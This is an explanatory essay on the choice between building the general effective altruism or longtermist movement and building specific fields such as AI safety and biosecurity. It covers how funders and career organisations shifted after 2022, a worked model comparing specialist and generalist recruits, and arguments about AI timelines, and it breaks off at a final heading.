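# Building a general longtermist movement or building specific fields such as AI safety

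## The two strategies and what separates them

People who want to protect humanity's long-term future have two ways to recruit others to the work. They can grow a general movement, whose members share some principles about doing good and then choose a problem. Or they can pick the problem themselves, such as the dangers of advanced AI or of engineered pandemics, and build a field around it. Funders, career advisers and student organisers have publicly debated how to balance the two since at least 2022. Most of them belong to effective altruism or got their start in it, and the debate uses its vocabulary.

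Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that asks how to do the most good with limited time and money, and acts on the answers. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile account by the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), traces the movement to two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and to an early concern with poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms. The movement calls each such problem area a cause. Cause prioritisation means comparing causes to decide where more money or work would do the most good, and cause neutrality is the willingness to work on whichever cause comes out best. A cause-neutral donor to malaria prevention would move the money to pandemic preparedness if someone showed that it saved more lives for the same sum.

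Longtermism, which grew out of EA, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists focus on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

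EA and longtermism are umbrella movements whose members share general principles and may work on any cause. Field-building means creating the courses, mentorship, jobs, venues and funding that let people work on one problem. Both strategies need a pipeline, the sequence of steps that takes a person from first hearing about a problem to working on it.

### What each strategy funds and asks

Money for the general movement goes to local and university groups, introductory courses, general conferences, online forums and broad career advice. These are for anyone who wants to do good but hasn't decided how. People often join through an introductory fellowship. *Introductory fellowship*, an entry on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), defines this as six to ten weeks of readings and discussion in groups of three to ten.

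The current online version, *Intro to effective altruism*, is free and lasts eight weeks. Each week involves two hours of preparation and a 90-minute discussion, which a facilitator leads for four to eight participants. The first week covers why it is worth thinking carefully about helping others, and the second covers how much efforts to help differ in what they achieve, with global poverty as one promising focus. In the third, participants discuss whether animal suffering should count and learn about expected value (the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability). The course also covers pandemics, climate change and careers. Applicants need a genuine interest but no prior knowledge. The organisers advertise that one past participant founded an alternative-protein project at Stanford, another campaigned for food fortification in South Africa, and a third started workshops on longtermism.

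Field-building money pays for people to learn about and work on one problem. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit that started in 2022, runs free courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity (preventing dangerous outbreaks, natural or deliberate). It says its mission is to build the workforce for a safe transition to advanced AI, and that it has trained over 5,000 professionals and raised $35 million. Its Technical AI Safety course takes 30 hours and covers current safety techniques, gaps in the research and where newcomers could contribute. The course is meant for machine-learning researchers, software engineers and policy professionals who need technical grounding. Participants must already know roughly how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained. Graduates can go on to a project course, where they contribute to research or engineering with weekly mentoring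 from an expert.

The EA course and the AI safety course take almost the same time, 28 and 30 hours. Expertise is a poor way to distinguish general courses from field-specific ones. BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, which introduces the incentives and risks of building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), is open to people of all backgrounds, and its biosecurity course doesn't require biology. Teachers and community leaders have been among the most impactful participants in its project course, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* page.

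A better test is how much the organisers have decided before the recruit arrives. Someone who finishes the EA course and concludes that malaria deserves her career more than AI does has used the course as its designers intended. If she concludes the same after an AI safety course, the field has lost a recruit. Organisers of a general movement need people who will change causes if the evidence changes, while those building a field need skilled people who will keep working on its problem. The field can take recruits whether they are motivated by moral conviction, professional curiosity or fear for their own children.

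### Between the umbrella and the single cause

Longtermism and existential risk fall between EA and AI safety in breadth, though the choice is often put as EA against AI safety. Longtermism is narrower than EA, and existential risk is narrower still, but both cover several problems.

| Organising idea | What a member accepts | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | One should do as much good as possible with the time and money one gives | Every cause, including global health and animal welfare |
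| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Whether to prevent extinction, improve values and institutions, or save resources for later |
| Existential risk | Some threats to humanity's survival or potential are serious enough to work on now | Which threat: AI, pandemics, nuclear war or another |
| A single field, such as AI safety | This problem deserves the work | Which approach to the problem is best |

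People do not always fit neatly into these positions, even though each is in theory a narrower version of the one above it. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Neel Nanda (2022) described himself as a full-time AI safety researcher who did not really identify as a longtermist. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise the sum of wellbeing) and gave people alive today priority over distant generations, but he thought these views had basically no important implications for what he should work on. A reader who replied with a diagram of three overlapping communities called them "intellectually & practically separable".

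Longtermists can also have priorities other than preventing catastrophe. They may care less about whether humanity survives than about how good its future is if it does. The *Better Futures Fellowship*, a nine-week programme built on research by MacAskill and colleagues, is for people deciding whether to work on improving that future. In November 2023, Tom Barnes noticed that EA organisations were replacing the language of longtermism with that of global catastrophic risk (*Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, 2023). He was mildly against the change because, although the new label might bring in more resources, projects for the long-term future unrelated to catastrophe would lose out. A funder who treats the two labels as synonyms will unintentionally drop those projects.

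Existential risk has its own academic institutions. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call the field "Existential Risk Studies" and date it to the past two decades. Its aims include identifying existential and catastrophic risks and mapping their possible causes. In May 2020, Stanford faculty and students launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative with an undergraduate summer research programme and a class on preventing human extinction. It had received over $1.5 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on the initiative. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended the initiative because it could enlarge the community of scholars and practitioners working on existential risks as a whole, according to the Founders Pledge page on the initiative.

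Students in a programme of this kind can weigh AI against pandemics, though they have little occasion to weigh either against malaria. Such a programme can also give rise to narrower fields. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has held workshops on subjects from the Biological Weapons Convention to gene drives. In 2015 it helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that, according to the centre's own *About us* page, contributed to establishing long-term AI safety as a field. This example of a broad community helping to start a specific one makes it harder to treat the two simply as rivals for money.

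### The older route from EA to a cause

For most of the decade before 2022, organisers tended to bring people to AI safety and biosecurity through philosophy. Claire Zabel, who led a team at Open Philanthropy that funded the growth of the longtermist community, describes the path that she and many colleagues took in *EA and Longtermism* (2023). Traits such as concern for others and a liking for quantitative reasoning first drew them to EA. They then encountered arguments about the importance of the far future and the technologies that might shape it. Some became longtermists and saw reducing existential risk as one of the main ways to act on that view. They would then compare the risks and choose one to work on.

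Newcomers to EA first learned to care about people far away and to compare the size of problems. Longtermism then extended that concern to people in the distant future. If most of the people who could ever live have not been born, the loss from extinction would be far greater than the deaths of those alive at the time, and even a small reduction in its probability may be worth devoting a career to.

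Organisers thought they needed the philosophy because the risks looked remote. Zabel says that existential risks once seemed less likely to arrive soon, or at all, so a person's views on EA and longtermism were more likely to decide whether she gave them priority. Some invented numbers show the dependence. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss among them is 8,000 lives, and a donor who cares only about the living could reasonably prefer to buy malaria nets. Count the generations who would never exist and the loss may be many thousands of times larger, enough to reverse the ranking. At a chance of 1 per cent the expected loss among the living is already 80 million, and future generations have much less work to do in the argument. (The donor also needs some means of lowering the risk, which neither calculation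 supplies.)

Another reason to begin with EA was that it had more accessible successes, in global health for instance, and Zabel grants that these made existential risk seem less strange by association. Some of her colleagues particularly wanted people with cosmopolitan, altruistic values around powerful technologies. Habit was probably a reason too. Nanda thought the movement's taste for philosophy was to be expected, since moral philosophers had founded it, and he complained that controversial moral claims filled its introductory talks and fellowships.

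*Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation*, an EA Forum post, objects that when people are led from effective altruism to longtermism, then to existential risks, and finally to biosecurity, they may drop off at any point. The post gives no measured rates, but if seven in ten people accepted each of the three steps after EA, about a third would reach biosecurity. Some of the rest may have no objection to biosecurity and disagree only about the moral weight of people who do not yet exist. The post proposes connecting people directly to fields and giving each field its own organisation for conferences, outreach, discussion and support of local groups.

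How bad the losses are depends on the evaluator's goals. A biosecurity funder would see a recruit who joins EA but goes to work on farm animal welfare as a failure of the pipeline, while someone unsure which cause matters most may see her as a success.

### FTX and the public debate

In November 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried had founded in 2019, collapsed after it emerged that customers' money had secretly gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the theft at over $8 billion in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, according to ABC News's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*. His foundation had been a large new source of longtermist money. Its Future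 Fund opened in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and planned to give away at least $100 million and up to $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. MacAskill, one of EA's founders, was among the five people who ran it. They resigned together on 10 November, unable to process any more grants. By then they had made about $100 million in grants, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry.

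The scandal gave people a new reason to distance AI safety from the EA name, but the case for direct recruitment predates it. Nanda published his post in February 2022. Zabel wrote hers that July as a retreat memo but didn't publish it until June 2023.

The same month, Arden Koehler's *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (2023) listed reasons for and against moving resources to specific fields, in an early structured public discussion of the choice. She used "EA per se" to mean building a community around EA's basic principles, whose members back a cause only as long as they think it does the most good.

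Most participants are arguing about where the next grant or the next organiser's year should go, given what both sides already have. Koehler's tentative best guess was that "a modest reallocation" towards fields was warranted. Zabel wanted a medium-sized one, as a trial for a few years, and explicitly rejected ending all recruitment through EA. A reply to Koehler's memo suggested that some percentage of EA-minded people work wholly on AI and some percentage wholly on EA's general principles. Even the post that proposed separate organisations for each field kept a general EA conference, mainly for people still undecided about their cause. Koehler and Zabel gave no figures for the shift they favoured or for the existing split.

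## How funders and career organisations changed course after 2022

Since 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which pays for a large part of both strategies, has moved much of its recruitment money towards AI. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, has moved nearly all its new work to AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and forum and supports hundreds of local groups, has stayed with the general movement. A new grant adds to what these three organisations already do.

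### Open Philanthropy: from longtermism to catastrophic risk

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy expected to spend far more on the movement. Zabel's team of four aimed to increase the number of people who wanted to work on longtermist projects and were well placed to do so. It had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. By March it had committed over $65 million for 2022, though some terms were unsettled, as Zabel reported in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). She hoped to double the giving several more times. Because money seemed so plentiful, she usually cared more about what a programme achieved per hour of a committed longtermist's time than per dollar. Scholarships looked good by that measure because they use little of anyone's time, though a lot of money.

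Zabel's list of projects that might absorb tens of millions of dollars more began with recruitment specifically for AI safety, through online courses and university groups. It also included books and videos about EA and longtermism, training in careful reasoning, and outreach beyond the English-speaking West. Because she was planning to expand both strategies before FTX collapsed, the collapse alone doesn't explain the funder's later emphasis on AI.

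After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments because more projects were competing for its money and it expected to raise its standard for grants. Its co-chief executive announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023 (Karnofsky, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*). That September, Open Philanthropy wrote that the field had less total funding than a year earlier, and that a worldwide boom of interest in AI risk had created more opportunities (*Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams*, 2023).

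Open Philanthropy also renamed Zabel's team in 2023, from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The larger Longtermism team became the "Global Catastrophic Risks Team". Open Philanthropy advertised jobs on that team in a blog post of 26 September, and used the new name for Zabel's team three days later. Zabel's essay of 2 June still used a version of her team's old name, so the change probably came between June and late September, unless she had kept an outdated name from her 2022 draft.

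Open Philanthropy also changed the team's stated purpose. *Longtermist EA movement-building team* described problems that could "eliminate or drastically worsen the future of sentient life". After renaming the team, Open Philanthropy described risks that "could endanger billions of people", with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI. It still mentioned the future of civilisation, but a recruit could now share the team's aim without caring much about distant generations.

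In November 2023, Barnes complained about the change of language and guessed that concern about public relations explained almost all of it. Zabel replied beneath his post that this was mostly untrue in her case. She wrote that people doing outreach had often wanted to talk about AI or catastrophic risks all along and had used the vocabulary of longtermism out of habit. Her preference for the newer term had since grown stronger because she increasingly expected advanced AI to arrive soon. Her draft predates the collapse of FTX, which supports her account of her own reasons but doesn't show why her colleagues adopted the name a year later.

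Other organisations made similar changes. The Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund, according to a note on Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023). Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, replaced its cause label "creating a better future" with "reducing global catastrophic risks". One of its researchers told Barnes that the new label was meant to include donors who worry about the next few decades as well as those who worry about extinction.

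### Where the recruitment money sits in 2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and turned its focus areas into funds that other donors can support. Two of these cover most of its work on catastrophic risk. One is for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and the other is Navigating Transformative AI, a name Open Philanthropy had recently given its AI programme, partly to correct the impression that it opposed AI development. A third fund pays for cross-cutting work outside those two, including projects that strengthen the EA movement, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*.

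The capacity-building team's AI work now falls under Coefficient Giving's AI fund, and its general work, including support for the EA community, falls under the cross-cutting fund. Coefficient Giving told EA Forum readers that the team's members, structure and work had not changed, and that it would continue to fund CEA. It also said the programme had always mixed AI projects with more general ones. However, the balance has shifted towards AI, and Asya Bergal, who has worked on the team since 2021, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team now focuses mostly on AI.

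The funder's calls for proposals reflect this division. In 2021 it had a single call for outreach projects, which it has since replaced with two: Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* and Coefficient Giving's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk, Effective Altruism* and other topics. The second call was still open in March 2026, when CSDE (2026), a research centre at the University of Washington, circulated it. It covers courses, fellowships, conferences and retreats for people at any career stage. Organisers of an EA course can still apply, but they now compete in a call that also covers biosecurity and forecasting.

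It is hard to tell from a grant's official category which strategy the grant supports. Under the aim of "growing and empowering" people focused on catastrophic risk, Open Philanthropy gave $600,000 to Giving What We Can, whose donors can choose among several causes, $22,450 to AI Safety Hungary, and about $35,000 to the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, partly for an introductory biosecurity course. All three grants appear on its *Giving What We Can general support* page. Counting the whole category as spending on either EA or particular fields would therefore misstate the split.

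### 80,000 Hours: nearly all new work on AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to research and publish on many others. In 2025 it announced a narrower strategy in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It argued that AGI might arrive within a decade, that laws and norms could still be influenced, and that few people were working on the risks. It also admitted that it lacked the staff to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that before covering other problems.

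It committed to doing little or no research on careers outside AI and less work on building the EA community. It did not expect to publish new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, but the old ones would stay online, though perhaps less prominently. The job board would keep listing some non-AI jobs that met a higher standard, because adding them takes little time from the search for AI jobs, whereas an article on another cause takes a writer away from AI. Career advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so they had less to change than the podcast team, whose show covered a variety of topics.

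The organisation judges work by how much it would help AI go better, so it can still advise on work that isn't strictly about AI, such as preventing AI-assisted biological attacks. It also went ahead with a printed book of its general career guide because the text was nearly finished and the book might bring new readers to its AI work.

80,000 Hours acknowledged that the causes it left would become more neglected. It said that Animal Advocacy Careers, Probably Good and CEA were already doing some of the work it was giving up. It also suggested that someone might found a new careers organisation for the parts of biosecurity and nuclear security unconnected with AI. 80,000 Hours still publishes on biosecurity, but funders interested in pandemics can't infer from this that the career route into the field has survived intact.

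80,000 Hours described the change as an application of EA principles. It said it had compared causes impartially and concluded that most of the best career opportunities now involved AGI. It did not think everyone should work on AI, and said it would reconsider if the evidence changed, though its threshold for abandoning the strategy was fairly high. In practice, it now does much less of the research that the people it advises would need to reach a different conclusion.

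80,000 Hours promised to revisit its goals after 2025. Since January 2026 it has revised one premise of its announcement, changing "AGI by 2030" to "within the next decade". It explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above half. It did not change its strategy. To judge the strategy, a funder would need evidence other than a revised forecast, such as how many people took useful jobs because of the new focus and how many people the other causes lost.

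### CEA: general principles, then renewed growth

CEA's board was also open to changing direction while it looked for a new chief executive, and the options included turning CEA into an AI organisation. The new chief executive, Zachary Robinson, rejected these options on 20 August 2024 in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*. Principles-first means promoting EA's general principles above any single cause. Robinson thought that work on specific fields could also be valuable, and that both approaches belonged in one portfolio, with CEA specialising in the general one.

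Existential risk nevertheless receives the most attention at CEA's events. At its EA Global conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content concerned questions common to several causes. Of the rest, 64 per cent concerned existential risk, 21 per cent global health and 15 per cent animal welfare. Robinson expected AI safety to keep receiving the most attention, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

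In 2024 CEA deliberately made growth a low priority. It cut spending by $5.9 million, or 24 per cent, and hired more than 20 people while it rebuilt its operations. In their strategy for 2025 and 2026, Robinson and his chief of staff (writing as Zach and Oscar) then promised the first concerted effort to grow EA since FTX collapsed. They aimed for growth of 7.5 to 10 per cent in 2025. Zach and Oscar (2026) reported growth of 20 to 25 per cent in every tier of engagement, after two years of moderate decline.

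The tiers count people by how involved they are in the movement, mainly through CEA's own programmes. Anyone who qualifies for a higher tier also counts in those below it.

| Tier | Who counts, for example | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Someone who views three pages of EffectiveAltruism.org or clicks a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Repeatedly engaged | Someone who finishes an online course or attends a regional conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
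| Starting to act | Mainly people who attend EA Global, which selects its participants | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Making a significant contribution | A recent participant who holds a recognisably high-impact job | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

A person can rise through the first three tiers without changing her job or giving any money away. For instance, CEA treats attendance at EA Global as a sign of commitment because its admissions standard resembles its idea of someone who has started to act. The highest tier is a closer measure of impact, but it omits donors and people whose contribution is harder to recognise. It also doesn't show how many of the 2,700 would hold the same jobs if CEA had never existed. For part of 2025 the figure is an extrapolation, because CEA lost access to the necessary data in November. CEA says it needs better evaluation to judge its cost-effectiveness, and a new director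 started work on this in January 2026.

The growth was also uneven. CEA ran nine EA Summits in 2025, up from three, and attendance at them rose from 409 to 1,095. Attendance at virtual events more than doubled, helped by a new one that was the largest CEA had ever held. The number of people who logged in to the EA Forum rose by only 1 per cent, and the number who both read at least 20 posts and wrote something stayed at about 1,800. CEA's success in filling more events is some evidence that people still want what the movement offers, but weaker evidence that interest in EA was rising on its own.

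CEA's growth doesn't seem to have come from a larger budget. It spent $21.8 million on operations in 2025, but that included an Oxford office and EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds it absorbed that July. Without them the total was $20.5 million, an increase of 0.4 per cent. CEA aimed for slower growth in 2026, 10 to 15 per cent per tier, so that staff could improve the programmes before expanding faster from 2027.

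### Who pays for the general movement

CEA had declined to move towards AI, but in 2024 Robinson wrote that most of its money came from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk capacity-building team, which had made that move. He felt it would be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and noted that CEA had to make progress on measures its funders cared about to get further grants.

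CEA still depends on this funder, though how heavily it does so in 2026 is uncertain. Bergal lists CEA among the team's biggest grantees, along with 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. CEA made diversifying its own income a goal for 2025 and 2026, and its leaders called reliance on single funders a huge risk to the community. But their 2026 report gives total spending but not income by donor, and they expect their new fundraisers to spend much of their time raising money for EA Funds rather than for CEA's own costs. Robinson's statement that one team provides the majority is probably still true, but a funder considering a grant to CEA should ask for the current share.

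The public totals allow only a rough comparison of the two strategies.

| Period | What the money was for | Amount | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Longtermist movement-building | about $17 million | Commitments that Zabel reported |
| 2020 | Longtermist movement-building | about $26 million | Commitments that Zabel reported |
| 2021 | Longtermist movement-building | about $60 million | Commitments that Zabel reported |
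| Early 2022 | Longtermist movement-building | over $65 million | Commitments, some with terms unsettled |
| 2022 | Technical AI safety | about $25 million | Cotra's estimate of recommended grants |
| 2025 | Catastrophic-risk capacity building, mostly for AI | over $150 million | Bergal's figure for money given |
| 2025 | CEA's operations | $21.8 million | CEA's spending, excluding grants by EA Funds |

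The technical safety figure comes from *New roles on my team* (2023) by Ajeya Cotra, who led that grantmaking. She had recommended a similar amount by October 2023 and thought it could double with more staff. That autumn, Open Philanthropy's separate AI governance programme aimed to distribute over $100 million a year. These grants pay for research and policy work as well as recruitment, so they reflect overall funding for the AI field more than spending on newcomers.

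Adding up the table would count some money twice, because the $150 million includes grants to CEA. The capacity-building figures also aren't directly comparable, since Zabel reported commitments and Bergal reported money given. Still, the later total of $150 million is two and a half times the $60 million for 2021, and most of the team's work now concerns AI. These figures don't show how much of the 2021 money already went to AI-specific projects.

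If the capacity-building team had paid all of CEA's operating costs in 2025, it would have used about 15 per cent of what it gave away that year. A modest change in the team's spending could therefore cause a crisis for the general movement.

More donors could change this, and Coefficient Giving is looking for them. For most of its history it worked mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its large joint funds so far include one of over $125 million against lead poisoning and another of over $120 million for economic growth, according to *The story behind our new name*. Neither pays for the recruitment discussed here. Partners can choose which fund to support, and Coefficient accepts that the resulting balance may differ from the one it thinks best. A new donor who cares only about AI would add money to the AI fund but not to support for EA.

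CEA's clearest fundraising success has also been for a specific cause. The Animal Welfare Fund, part of EA Funds, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The Long-Term Future Fund operated at a minimal level while CEA looked for a full-time chair, and CEA expected to relaunch it with a new scope and name.

### A division of labour, unevenly funded

Since 2022, funders and career organisations seem to have divided their efforts between general community building and specific fields, rather than shifting entirely to the latter. CEA is expanding its general programmes, and Coefficient Giving still funds this work while spending more on AI. When 80,000 Hours was reducing its own community building, it named CEA as one of the organisations that would continue that work. In a job advertisement, Coefficient Giving gives its capacity-building team the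 tasks of strengthening research fields related to AI and supporting a broader community concerned with catastrophic risk.

The work is divided unevenly, however. The largest funder has turned most of its recruitment effort to AI, and 80,000 Hours, the career organisation with the longest-standing interest in many causes, has largely stopped researching the others. CEA remains general but gives existential risk more space than global health and animal welfare combined. 80,000 Hours also gave up some work before anyone else had been assigned to it. Careers advice on biosecurity and nuclear security outside AI was left to whoever might start an organisation to provide it.

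AI recruitment already has a large and growing source of money, whereas one funder could shrink the general movement's large programme. A grant that provided CEA with a second major backer would give it some independence as well as fund more activity. Whether a donor should prefer this to funding another AI safety course depends on how confident they are that AI deserves priority and how soon the work needs to produce results.

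## How certainty about a cause and the time available change the answer

In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, Koehler wrote that people who become more confident that some problems are much more pressing than others have less reason to stay neutral between causes or to look for one that everyone has missed. She thought this was one of the strong arguments for specialising, though she accepted it only as far as the extra confidence is justified. She suspected that it might be the crux of the debate, since several of her own reasons for supporting EA would matter much less to someone certain that AI matters most.

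Koehler called specialising on these grounds "taking a bet", a phrase 80,000 Hours later used about its own move to AI. A donor who supports AI safety, biosecurity and animal welfare separately has some protection against being wrong about AI. But this still takes money away from the general movement, which Koehler described as having been an engine for creating new fields, and the next important problem may fall outside all three.

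### Why the first allocation is hard to correct

Koehler also worried that mistakes would be harder to correct if funders built separate fields. Members of a general movement often try to stay "up for grabs", so they can keep moving to the field with the best case. She thought this was why more and more of the community had moved to existential risk. With separate fields, it would be harder to draw people from less pressing problems to the most pressing one, so getting the initial allocation right would matter much more.

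Suppose a funder supports 100 recruits, 70 in AI safety and 30 in biosecurity, and later decides that 40 and 60 would have been better. If half of the AI safety recruits are willing to move, the funder can reach that split by transferring 30 of them. If only one in ten will move, 7 people change fields, and the funder has to find about 58 new biosecurity recruits to reach the same proportions.

This argument is weaker for a field that is growing quickly. A field that grows by a quarter each year triples in five years, so even if nobody leaves, about two-thirds of its members will by then have joined after the first allocation. A funder can steer newcomers more easily than people with established careers. Koehler's example also shows only that people will move towards existential risk. Someone who left global health for AI at 23 may be much less willing to leave AI for something else at 35.

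### A model of one recruit

How confident would a funder need to be before specialising? The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It compares a specialist, who trains for today's top field and stays there, with a generalist, who also starts in that field but may leave if another becomes more important. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that today's top field is still the best use of a recruit.
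- *r* is what the specialist is worth if it isn't, where a specialist in the best field is worth 1.
- *g* is the generalist's skill relative to the specialist's.
- *s* is the chance that the generalist really switches when she should.

The expected values are:

Specialist = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

Generalist = *g*[*p* + (1 − *p*)(*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*)]

If the field remains the top priority, the specialist is worth 1 and the generalist is worth *g*. If it doesn't, the specialist is worth *r*. The generalist is still worth *g* if she switches to the new top field, but only *g* times *r* if she stays.

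If *r* = 0.2, *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.8, the specialist's value is 0.2 + 0.8*p* and the generalist's is 0.48 + 0.32*p*. These are equal when *p* is about 0.58, so a funder who is more than about 58 per cent confident that the field will remain the best one should prefer the specialist.

That threshold depends heavily on whether people switch. If *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the specialist wins whenever *p* is above 0.31. Members of a general movement who say they would change causes may not do so, because by the time the evidence changes they may have spent years acquiring skills, colleagues and a reputation in one field. Those who stay are in effect specialists with less skill. The formula also ignores that specialists sometimes switch. If they have a 20 per cent chance of switching, against 50 per cent for generalists, the original threshold drops from 0.58 to about 0.38.

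Relative skill matters about as much. With *s* back at 0.5 and specialists unable to change fields, raising *g* from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the threshold to 0.77. If generalists are as skilled as specialists, they are the better choice at any confidence short of certainty.

If a field that is no longer the best is still half as valuable as the one that replaced it (*r* = 0.5), the threshold falls to 0.33, because staying in the wrong field loses less value. The threshold rises when the best field is much more valuable than the rest. People in EA often argue for concentrating on the most important cause because causes differ enormously in importance. In the model, larger differences also make it more valuable to be able to switch fields.

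### Adding a deadline

A specialist may also start useful work sooner. Suppose she needs two years to start and the generalist needs four, and that their work counts only until a deadline, such as the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each recruit's value is then multiplied by the number of years she can work before the deadline. The table gives the confidence above which the specialist is worth more, with *r* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.8.

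| Years until the deadline | Half of generalists switch when they should | One in five switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specialist always wins | Specialist always wins |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Start-up time ignored | 0.58 | 0.31 |

If the deadline is five years away, the specialist works for three years and the generalist for one. The specialist's three years, even in the wrong field (3 × 0.2 = 0.6), are worth more than one year from a generalist who has a 50 per cent chance of moving to the right field (0.48). The generalist's two lost years matter less when the deadline is further away.

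The difference in starting dates produces this whole effect. If both recruits needed two years, the threshold would be 0.58 however far away the deadline was. Introductory courses take only about 30 hours, so a two-year gap would have to come from the time the generalist then spends choosing a cause and training for it. An EA group that helped its members choose a cause in months would remove much of the specialist's advantage under a short deadline.

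The main thing the model leaves out is that recruits recruit others. If a general movement and a field start at the same size, and the movement grows by 15 per cent a year while the field grows by 10, the movement will be about 1.6 times as large after ten years and 3.8 times as large after thirty. That could easily outweigh a skill penalty of 20 per cent. But the field could equally grow faster, since its researchers can train others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, puts the EA community's historical growth at 10 to 25 per cent a year, and warns that over long periods a movement may fizzle out, drift from its values or lose its resources. CEA's two years of decline before 2025 show that growth isn't guaranteed.

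The model also uses the same *p* for every deadline. A field has more time to lose its priority over thirty years than over ten, so *p* should probably be lower for distant deadlines, which further favours the generalist. Readers of Koehler's memo disagreed about how long even global health would stay pressing. One expected it to remain so almost permanently. Another calculated that economic growth of 4 per cent a year would multiply incomes fifty-fold in a century, so the equivalent of someone living on $1.50 a day now would have $75.

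The model also omits the cost of finding each recruit, the chance that a general movement discovers a problem nobody has considered, and diminishing returns as more people join a field. It assumes that work has no value after the deadline, which is wrong for anyone trying to improve the world after advanced AI arrives.

### MacAskill's argument about timelines

In a 2023 comment on Koehler's memo, MacAskill linked the choice of movement to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. He thought an AI-specific movement looked more compelling if the timeline is very short, for example less than ten years, and EA looked comparatively better if it is longer than thirty. He gave three reasons for the latter. First, technology, geopolitics and knowledge can change over decades, and an adaptable movement can respond. Second, it is harder to predict which skills will be useful,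 so it helps that EA is accessible to more kinds of people. Third, EA might benefit more from compounding, as recruits bring in further recruits. MacAskill began to quantify the compounding but ran out of time, and he wasn't certain what the result would be.

He had recently come to expect AI sooner, but thought long timelines still deserved significant weight. At the time, the best guess of forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that superintelligence would arrive within a decade. But they gave a 10 per cent chance that even "weakly general" AI would arrive only after 2050, and about a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence would take more than thirty years after that. Regulation or some unforeseen bottleneck could slow progress. Even without a slowdown, the AI problem could become less urgent if making the systems safe turned out to be easy or if enough other people were working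 on it.

MacAskill concluded from this that the community might concentrate on short and fairly long timelines, and pay less attention to those in between. If AI comes soon, few people will have prepared for it, so each of them can have an outsized effect. If it comes late, EA's growth and adaptability will have time to help. Someone could work on AI for ten years and then reconsider. He supported a significant reallocation from EA to AI, but he couldn't tell whether the community would end up moving too little or too much.

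MacAskill treated student groups as a special case. He estimated that most 18-year-olds would need at least five years before they could contribute meaningfully to AI safety, so they would miss at least half of the critical period if it is the next ten years. Much of the benefit of recruiting students therefore comes if AI arrives later, and he thought EA was the better movement to build for that case. Forethought similarly argues that outreach to high-school and college students seems much less valuable if AI can do all AI research and development without people by the end of 2027 than if this happens by 2035 or 2045.

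One reader objected that the five-year estimate might hold for technical research but less so for organising a petition or building support for a protest. The estimate is also of little use to a funder considering courses for people who are already engineers or officials. A 35-year-old security specialist may need only months to become useful. Short timelines strengthen the case for teaching her AI safety much more than the case for replacing a university's EA group with an AI safety group.

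### When rapid change makes flexibility more useful

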